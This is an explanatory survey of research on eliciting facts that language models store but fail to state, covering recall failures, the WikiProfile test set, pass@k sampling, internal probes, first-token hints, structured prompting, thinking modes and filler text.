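# Eliciting latent factual knowledge from language models through prompting and reinforcement learning

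## Facts a model holds but does not state

A large language model is a neural network that learns many facts about the world as it learns to continue text, but it does not reliably state those facts when asked. Researchers try to find out which facts a model holds but does not state, and how to draw them out by changing the prompt or training the model further.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash for the name of the 10th King of Nepal. With its reasoning mode off, the model had to answer at once and wrongly gave "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it first listed the kings of Nepal in order and then gave the right name, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. It had no search engine or document to consult, so the information it needed was already in the model when it answered wrongly. *Thinking to recall*, a shorter account for general readers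 by Gekhman and Herzig (2026), compares the earlier kings to a warm-up. The list still helped after the researchers removed the 10th king from it.

### How a model produces an answer

This section concerns parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its weights alone. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A closed-book question tests this knowledge because the prompt contains no supporting text and the model cannot search. Other systems add retrieved context to the prompt, meaning text or database entries from an outside source. The list of kings is a set of elicited facts because it came from the model's own weights, though it then served much the same purpose as a retrieved passage. "Supplied evidence" covers both retrieved context and elicited facts once they are in the prompt of the model that answers.

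A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same question gets the same answer every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a repeated question can get different answers.

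Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can hide a correct answer that the model also considers likely. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives the example of models that output "Seattle" as the capital of Washington state while assigning a high probability to "Olympia". The output alone looks like a plain error, but sampling the same question many times would sometimes produce "Olympia". An answer's accessibility is how often it appears in such samples, and *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from 128 samples per question.

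A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the correct answer has probability p on each draw, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, greedy decoding will usually return a different answer. Yet the correct answer appears at least once in 16 samples with probability 56%, and in 128 samples with probability above 99%. Repeated sampling also raises the score of a model that is guessing. A model that guesses at random among ten plausible answers, one of them correct, has an 81% chance of giving the correct one at least once in 16 samples (its pass@16), so a high score over many samples does not by itself show that the fact is in the weights.

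### Four reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a model cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to point out that an accuracy score records the failure but not its cause. The failure can have at least four causes, which call for different remedies.

The model may never have stored the fact, which is common for obscure subjects. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) built questions in Arabic and English on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and sampled eight answers to each from five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. They labelled a fact unknown when fewer than a quarter of the valid answers were right. By this measure, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. Within Google's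 Gemma-4 family, going from 12 to 31 billion parameters raised the share of facts known in Arabic from 6.5% to 12.9%, but more than 80% were still unknown.

Aijaz and colleagues argue that these are real gaps, because 91–98% of the unknown facts never produced the right answer in any of the eight samples. Eight failed samples are weak evidence that a fact is absent, since *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate and still failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts. Stronger evidence is that models from different families miss largely the same facts, as they would if their training data had the same gaps, although with so many unknowns, much of that overlap would arise by chance. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the facts may be in the weights but beyond recovery, and add that this makes no practical difference, but the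 distinction matters to anyone who hopes to recover them.

A model may also give a wrong answer about a fact it encodes, meaning a fact that some other test can draw out. This is a recall failure. A likely example is failing to answer "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" Text about Oasis tends to name the band before the club, so a model that can say where Oasis played its first gig may still be unable to answer the reverse question. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Fixing a missing fact requires more training data or a larger model, whereas a better prompt or further training of the same model may fix a recall failure. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main bottleneck for the strongest models they tested on facts from Wikipedia.

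In other cases, a model can recall a fact but its developers have trained it to withhold it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that the Chinese Qwen3 models gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally gave true ones.

Finally, a question may require several facts at once. A model can know that Hamlet was a prince of Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, but still fail to name the capital of Hamlet's country. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong, and credits Press and colleagues with documenting it in the GPT-3 models in 2022. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on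 20 such questions. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the questions correctly. They typically stopped halfway, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

Larger models have the problem too, at least when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested models only on chains of facts in which the model could answer every link on its own. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of two-fact questions correctly from memory, but at most 12% of four-fact questions. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names so that memory could not help, the same models answered every two-fact question correctly. The difficulty therefore lies less in combining two facts than in doing so from memory.

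Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that require combining two facts, against 9.7% for the much older GPT-4. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after each question, and Gemini's score fell to 46% without them.

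Most research on eliciting facts with prompts and reinforcement learning concerns recall failures, because in those cases the answer is already in the weights. The line between recall failures and other failures is not sharp. Finding the 10th king in an ordered list takes a little counting, so the Nepal question involves some combination, although Gekhman and colleagues treat it as a case of recall. And when no known prompt brings out a fact, we can't tell from the model's outputs whether it ever stored that fact.

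### From fill-in-the-blank tests to closed-book questions

The first systematic tests were fill-in-the-blank exercises. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took facts from sources such as Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into a sentence with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The best model, Google's BERT-large, did so for 32.3% of the facts in the largest set.

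Many more correct answers appeared below BERT's top prediction, and the right word was among its top ten for around 60% of the facts. When asked for Joe Cocker's music label, BERT-large ranked the reference answer, Capitol, fourth, behind EMI, BMG and Universal. The model usually predicted the right type of answer, though often not the correct one.

Petroni and colleagues had written one sentence template by hand for each relation, and they noticed that other templates did better or worse. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on the models' factual knowledge. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that bound by searching for better wordings. They mined some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact, and made others by translating a prompt into German and back. In one example, BERT completed "DirectX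 is developed by ___" with a probability of about 35% for Intel and 11% for Microsoft, the correct answer. When the prompt was "___ released the DirectX", the same model ranked Microsoft first, with 17%.

Using the best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several prompts raised it to 39.6%. So a failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

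The phrase "lower bound" needs some care, because a right answer can be a guess. In the same test set, more than half of the native-language questions have the answer "French", and a program that always gives the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% overall without using any information about the people and places in question. A better prompt might recover a stored fact, or it might only steer the model towards the more common answers. Jiang and colleagues therefore also reported a stricter score that gives each distinct answer equal weight, and the same program scores 2.2% on it.

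Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, replaced single-word blanks with ordinary questions and free-form answers. They called the task "closed-book question answering" because the model, like a student in a closed-book exam, can't look anything up and must have memorized the material beforehand. They trained Google's T5 models on question-and-answer pairs, gave them no documents, and decoded greedily. Scores rose with model size. On the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the 220-million-parameter model got 29.1% and the 11-billion-parameter model got 50.1%. Extra pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the larger model's score to 60.5%.

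In a manual review of 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong on one question set, only 62% were real errors. Some of the rest differed from the reference answer only in phrasing. Others were correct but missing from the reference list. For example, when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, the model named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, but the reference answer was "florida". Some questions had no fixed answer. Such scoring errors become a serious problem when the score is used to train a model.

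### Training by reward

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a question, and a scoring procedure assigns the output a number, the reward. An update then adjusts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable, and the process repeats with new samples from the updated policy. Yang and colleagues use a very simple version for factual questions, in which the output is a short answer with no reasoning and the reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Their main algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each output against the other outputs for the same question. If every sampled answer is wrong, they all receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that question in that round.

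The reward comes from a frozen verifier, a scoring program or model that stays unchanged while the policy learns. One kind is a grader, which compares the output with the reference answer or a body of text. Yang and colleagues use a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the grader because exact matching would penalize correct answers in unexpected wording, much as happened with T5. The other kind is a frozen answerer. The policy writes facts relevant to the question, an unchanged model tries to answer using them, and its success determines the policy's reward. The policy is therefore rewarded for writing statements that are useful to another model, which are not necessarily true.

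### Why this matters for oversight

When a model being tested for dangerous knowledge gives a wrong answer about a chemical weapon, it may lack the information, or it may later reveal it to someone with a better prompt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and lists efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities among the open problems. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to the configuration tested unless it describes how the testers tried to elicit the capability. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain tasks, the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

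Some developers' safety rules account for facts a model holds but does not state. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which includes fine-tuning among its elicitation methods. Testers train the model to do better on the capability they are worried about, with resources scaled to what a likely attacker would have. Reinforcement learning on factual questions is one way to do that, but it makes the result harder to interpret. A model that answers correctly after training may have already held the fact, learned it during the training, or become better at guessing.

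## Measuring stored facts that the model fails to recall

The number of recall failures researchers find in a model depends on how they test whether it has stored a fact. They have tried giving the model a familiar lead-in text, asking the same question many times, scoring candidate answers, and supplying the first few letters of the answer. With any of these methods, researchers can mistake a good guess for a stored fact, though the risk is lower with some than with others.

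### WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues built a test set called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which most models have probably seen in training. It contains 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia paragraph from the point where Paterson's name should appear. The other ends the same text with a question about the bassist's name, because a chat model might write a sensible continuation without naming him.

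Four more questions test whether the model can state the fact without the paragraph. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. In each pair, one question uses wording close to Wikipedia's and the other uses conversational wording. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a grader, Gemini-2.5-Pro, marked the answers. The question grade is

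g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Vague or partly correct answers don't count, so three correct answers, one incorrect and four vague ones give a grade of 0.75.

A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the lead-in text. It *knows* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 on all four open questions without that text. Calderon and colleagues tested encoding with thinking (any text the model writes for itself before it answers) switched off, so that the model could not work out the answer from other facts. They tested knowing both with and without thinking.

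Each fact falls into one of five profiles. An encoded fact counts as direct recall if the model answers correctly without thinking, as recall with thinking if it answers correctly only with thinking, and as a recall failure if it answers incorrectly either way. A fact that the model does not encode is an encoding failure, unless the model answers correctly with thinking, which Calderon and colleagues call inference without encoding. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models.

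| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

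The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26–34% of them. Thinking reduced that to 11–12%. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not recall directly. Models that Calderon and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step recovered a smaller share. Based on the figures in the table, GPT-4.1 recovered about a third of such facts and Gemma 3 27B about a fifth.

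These figures date from February 2026, and the newest models they cover are Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary covers the same 13 models. Later models may score higher or lower, since GPT-5.2 encoded and recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.

Calderon and colleagues found that larger Gemma 3 models directly recalled a larger share of the facts they encoded. The share was 6% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 24% for the 4-billion one, 37% for the 12-billion one and 47% for the 27-billion one. They conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access, though these figures suggest that access does improve. Recall failures still make up a larger share of all facts in the bigger models because those models store more facts that they can fail to recall.

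Gemini 3 Pro was worse at recalling rare facts than popular ones. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store rare facts almost as well as popular ones but have trouble recalling them. But the encoding scores are so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely not to be recalled once encoded. Rarity still seems to affect storage, although most of the model's errors on rare facts are errors of recall.

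Reverse questions were also harder. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 got both direct questions right for 82.9% and both reverse questions right for 74%. Yet when the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the link exists in both directions and that the model only has trouble producing the answer. That is plausible, but multiple choice also lets a model eliminate options. For example, one question asks which band Paterson formed with ex-members of Friends Again, and a model can rule out one of the four options, Friends Again, from the wording alone.

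### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Under WikiProfile's rules, a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two questions, but knows it only if it passes all four. This difference alone would create a gap between encoded and known facts. A model that passed each question 90% of the time, independently of the others and with no help from the lead-in text, would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time and all four 66% of the time. It would therefore be scored as encoding nearly every fact but failing to recall about a third of them, much like the strongest real models.

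Successes in real models are not independent, so the effect there should be smaller. GPT-5 knew about 65% of its encoded facts under the stricter rule, which counts all four questions, and 82.9% when only the direct questions counted, so the reverse questions account for about half of the shortfall. Calderon and colleagues also broke down the failures by direction. In the larger models, only 15–30% of the facts counted as not known were missed in both directions. For most of the others, the model could state the fact when asked in one direction, which is a milder failure of recall than the image of a lost key suggests.

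A gap remains after this correction. GPT-5 encoded 95% of all the facts but recalled about 79% on direct questions alone, and both figures concern the same answers. The 16-point difference is still more than three times the share of facts it failed to encode.

Calderon and colleagues also checked other parts of their method. When they raised the threshold for g(q) from 0.5 to as high as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and the share of recall failures increased. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Direct questions have the same answer as the lead-in tests, so selecting encoded facts could have favoured them, but the difference between directions remained without that selection. Changing the wording made no significant difference to overall success rates in any of 104 comparisons, though these comparisons would not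 reveal whether a model succeeds on different facts with each wording.

The lead-in text is a more serious worry, because its median length is 100 words and a well-informed model might guess how it ends. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to remove answers that were easy to guess, such as the country in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ___". About a third of the 33,709 candidates passed this and related checks. However, the screening instructions list a passage about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens as suitably difficult. The passage mentions that the stadium hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the first modern Olympics, so a model could complete it by knowing where those Olympics took place, without having stored anything about the stadium.

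Calderon and colleagues manually reviewed the 237 facts for which the four leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. This is a good way to find faulty questions, but it was not designed to catch lead-ins that are too easy and is poorly suited to doing so. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts when tested with the same lead-ins, which suggests that the text alone does not give most answers away. But a larger model knows more and so guesses better. A cleaner test would use lead-ins about events after the model's training and count how often it still gave the right answer.

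The best evidence that the lead-in test identifies stored facts comes from the results with thinking. For 21.5% of the facts, GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions without thinking but passed all four with it, both times without lead-in text, which is unlikely to happen by luck. These facts make up almost two-thirds of those that GPT-5 encoded but did not recall directly. Thinking also recovered at most 20% of the facts that had failed the lead-in test, which fits the idea that it mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored. GPT-5 missed the rest of the encoded facts, 12% of the total, even with thinking. The lead-in test is the only evidence that these are stored, and GPT-5 may have passed it on some of them by guessing.

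So the central claim holds for the strongest models in the study, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the definitions, and the claim applies to a favourable set of facts. The five open models that Aijaz and colleagues tested on Arabic Wikipedia showed little sign of having stored most of the facts.

### Asking the same question many times

A simpler test is to sample many answers to the plain question and see whether the right one ever appears. If c of n samples are correct, the answer's accessibility is c/n, and researchers usually estimate pass@k from the same batch as

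pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the batch are all wrong. With one correct answer in 16 samples, pass@4 is 25%.

Failing to find a correct answer, even in many samples, is weak evidence that the fact is absent. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries on average, 128 samples will all miss it with probability 0.999^128, or about 88%. Even 1,000 samples will all miss it 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if n samples are all wrong, the true chance of a correct answer per sample could still be as high as about 3/n, or 2.3% for 128 samples. The rule is too rough for eight samples, where the exact limit is 31%.

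Sampling settings also affect pass@k. Many experiments use top-p sampling, which keeps only enough of the most likely tokens at each step to cover, say, 95% of the probability, and discards the rest. If the right answer starts with a discarded token, no number of samples will produce it in that form. The same model can therefore have a pass@k of zero under one setting and well above zero under another.

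Guessing is a smaller problem when there are many possible answers. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for the codes of medical terms in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (loss of coordination). The model got 2.8% of 800 codes right with greedy decoding. They then sampled 50 answers per term and counted a fact as latent if at least one was correct. The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so random guessing would pass this test only about 0.3% of the time. One correct answer is therefore much stronger evidence that the model has stored the fact than it would be for a question with ten plausible answers. The model also learned the facts that passed more quickly than the others in later fine-tuning.

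A model that answers a question correctly in one of eight attempts has some access to the fact, but it isn't reliable like a model that answers correctly in all eight. Calderon and colleagues therefore estimated, for each question, the chance that at least a given share of eight answers would be correct. When the required share is low, this measure resembles pass@k, and when it is high, it measures consistency. Thinking improved results at both low and high thresholds for the models trained to think. For most of the Gemma 3 models, step-by-step reasoning made at least one correct answer more likely but consistent success less likely, as expected if it mainly made the answers more varied. Recall would have appeared to improve in these models if only pass@k had been reported.

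### Scoring answers the model does not give

Some facts don't appear even in very large samples of a model's answers. *Inside-Out* looks for them by testing whether signals from the model separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was not among them.

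They then gave every candidate a score and formed all the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Their measure of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A K of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it would write the answer, or that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer is right. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations on the question and answer as input. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that it could not learn the test facts from its training data.

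In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. By these probabilities, the two correct answers ranked higher in only three of their eight comparisons with the four wrong ones. When asked to judge each answer, the model gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones, for a K of 1.

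A random ordering of six answers would put both correct ones on top once in 15 tries, so a single case like this is weak evidence. The averages are more convincing, because the probe gave a higher K than any output-based score for every model and question type. Its relative advantage averaged 40% but ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies a lot between models of similar size.

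In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% on a stricter count, which also required that no other correct wording had appeared and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Probes could therefore find facts that sampling misses, but the practical gain is limited because someone has to supply the missing answer. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

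A high rank may not prove that the model has stored the fact. Recognizing an answer may take less information than producing it, and a model could prefer "Volvo Buses" partly because the question mentions a Volvo. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing types of question whose answers are hard to guess. But in the most striking cases, the reference answer is also the only candidate that the model did not write, so the probe might respond to some feature of that answer other than its correctness. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that the internal signals of a correct answer carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. A probe that works for record labels may therefore not work for a different kind of question.

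Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may only need the right context to recall some of this hidden knowledge. If so, a fact that seems to be visible only inside the network might appear in the model's output when the prompt resembles the passage where the model learned it. Researchers can test this without access to the weights, which matters for commercial models because their weights are usually private.

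### Giving the model the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tried a much smaller hint than a Wikipedia paragraph. They started the model's response with the first token of the reference answer and let the model continue. If the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, the hint might be the "P" of "Paris". They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. Their main results exclude one-token answers because the hint would give away the whole answer.

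The hint corrected between 22% and 49% of the models' errors, and over 40% for all but the three weakest models. It also made some previously correct answers wrong, about 4–5% of them in the largest models. For Llama-3.1-8B, giving only the first token fixed more errors than lengthening the hint did afterward. This suggests that many of the errors arise when the model starts with the wrong token and then completes the answer fluently.

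Sok and colleagues used wrong first tokens as a control. On the TriviaQA questions for which Llama-3.1-8B had a plausible wrong first token, it scored 66.3% without a hint, 86.1% when given the right first token, and 51.7% when given its own most likely wrong one. Random tokens lowered accuracy in every model, and a neutral opening ("Given the question, my answer is:") changed it by less than one percentage point.

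These controls show that the hint has to be right. They don't show whether it reminds the model of a fact or just narrows the options, since a model forced to start with the wrong letters is unlikely to reach the right answer in either case. Someone who has never heard of the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris from a "P". The benefit also grew with the number of characters in the token, so at least part of it probably comes from the information in the hint.

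To separate the two explanations, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They included only cases where the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities and the correct one was not among its top candidates. If the hint merely narrowed the options, the model should continue "P" and "L" with equal confidence. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

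That difference is not due to chance, since each model was tested on well over a thousand questions. However, it is modest, and we can't use it to determine with any certainty whether a model has stored a particular fact. The test gives good evidence that some of the errors are recall failures, but the 22–49% of errors that the hint corrects is better read as an upper range for recall failures than as a count of them.

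Sok and colleagues also compared the hint with repeated sampling, in which two Llama models reasoned step by step 16 times per question without a hint. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once on 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The two methods therefore tend to recover the same facts. Sok and colleagues say that Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as encoded if any of the 16 attempts succeeds, but WikiProfile tests encoding with lead-in text and no thinking, and requires a majority of correct answers. One success in 16 attempts is easier to get than a majority, either by luck or by working out the answer from other facts.

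Only someone who already knows the answer can supply the hint, so Sok and colleagues tried to do without it. They had Llama-3.1-8B continue from each of 36 possible first characters, then chose the answer it was most confident in. One of the continuations was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong opening. The search gained about as much as beam search, a standard method that tracks several likely continuations instead of one.

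## Prompts that help a model recall

Unlike the first-token hint, a prompt for everyday use has to help the model without revealing any of the answer. Some prompts reword the question, but most get the model to write something relevant before it answers.

### The main methods

Researchers developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2023, on models much weaker than today's. Scores from that time are a poor guide to current models, but the ideas are still in use.

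The simplest method is to search for a better wording, as Jiang and colleagues did for BERT. A user of a chat model could ask both "Who was the 10th King of Nepal?" and "Which king came tenth in Nepal's line of monarchs?" and compare the answers. The model still answers immediately, so rewording helps only if some version of the question makes the right answer the most likely one. Wording may matter less for recent models, since Calderon and colleagues found that varying it barely changed overall success rates.

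Generated-knowledge prompting has two steps. The first prompt contains a few example questions, each followed by a relevant fact, and then the new question. The model writes facts for the new question, such as "Prithvi Narayan Shah was the first king of unified Nepal." The second prompt places these facts before the question, and either the same model or a different one answers it.

In recitation, the model writes a whole passage instead of separate facts. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) introduced this method as RECITE. The prompt contains a few example questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. Given a new question, the model first writes a similar passage from memory and then uses it to answer. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to recite, using Wikipedia paragraphs paired with artificial questions. The recited passage serves much the same purpose as WikiProfile's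 lead-in text, but the model has to write it itself.

Press and colleagues, who documented the compositionality gap, proposed Self-Ask to narrow it. The prompt contains examples in which a question leads to follow-up questions. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, the model would write "Which country was Hamlet a prince of?", answer "Denmark", ask for the capital of Denmark, and then give the final answer. Step-Back prompting has the model answer a more general question first. To name the 10th King of Nepal, the model would start by answering "Who were the kings of Nepal, in order?"

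The least specific method is to add "think step by step" to the prompt and let the model choose what to write. Models trained to think now do this by default, and often produce lists and side questions much like those the older prompts elicited.

Structured prompting gives the model steps to follow. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues designed such prompts for *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025). One of their multiple-choice questions is about the meaning of the medical code 57.95, with four options. When asked directly, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly chose a treatment for high pressure in the eye. Given a structured prompt to recall the code's general category, assess each option and then choose, the model wrote that category 57 covers bladder operations and correctly chose the replacement of a urinary catheter.

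For questions without a formal hierarchy, their prompt asks the model to identify the type of fact, recall relevant facts and then answer. Kimi-K2.5 first gave the capital of Poni Province as "Boulounga". With the structured prompt, it wrote that Poni is a province of Burkina Faso and gave the right answer, Gaoua.

### Thinking on and off

Writing first has an obvious use in the Hamlet question, which has two steps, but it is less clear why it would help with a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues investigated this with three models that can run with thinking on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so a difference in accuracy can't come from a difference in stored knowledge.

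They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is [X] married to?" For each question, they sampled 100 answers in each mode. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and often by more when k was large. To sum up each pair of curves in one number, they used

Ω = Σ k · (ONₖ − OFFₖ) / OFFₖ ÷ Σ k, with k running from 1 to 100,

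where ONₖ and OFFₖ are pass@k with thinking on and off. This is an average of the relative gains in which pass@100 counts 100 times as much as pass@1. It therefore mostly measures whether thinking brings out answers that the model would otherwise almost never give.

Ω was highest for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models, and Gekhman and colleagues infer that weaker models have more hidden knowledge. This inference calls for caution because relative gains are larger when the starting score is low, and because Qwen's sampling settings differed between modes. Following its developers' recommendations, they set top-p to 95% with thinking on and 80% with it off. The lower setting discards more unlikely answers, which could account for part of Qwen's gain at large k. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the same settings in both modes.

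The gains from thinking don't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 questions need only one step, and thinking did not help more on questions labelled complex than on simple ones. But there were few complex questions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

Thinking can also raise accuracy by leading a model to attempt more questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's right answers from 12.6% to 22.4% but its wrong ones from 29.1% to 48.1%. If these are shares of all questions, the model attempted 42% of them without thinking and 71% with it, and was right on about three in ten attempts either way. GPT-5's improvement was more useful because its right answers rose from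 20.1% to 41.4% while its wrong ones fell from 24.5% to 14.9%.

Gekhman and colleagues' pass@k counts only right answers, so some of the gain they found from thinking in Gemini-2.5-Flash may come from fewer refusals. In those cases, the model would state more correct answers, but thinking would not have helped it recall them.

Thinking can also make answers worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to the same TriviaQA questions with and without thinking. Thinking corrected some wrong answers, but it also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

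### Filler text

One possible explanation for the benefit is that thinking gives the model more computation. A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, and it can use the results from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Writing more text before the answer therefore allows more processing, whatever the text is about.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original thinking, and then had the model answer. Single-answer accuracy rose from 0.206 with thinking off to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

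The model might work better in thinking mode whatever the filler's length, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. To control for this, the researchers wrote "Let me think." only once. The long filler did consistently better than the single sentence, so length itself matters. But the rise from 0.206 to 0.262 compares thinking mode with non-thinking mode, so it includes any benefit from the mode as well as the benefit from length.

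In one example, the researchers asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it restated the question, planned a web search that it could not carry out, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler but not after the single sentence. The two years are so close that luck could explain this case, but luck is a less likely explanation for the averages.

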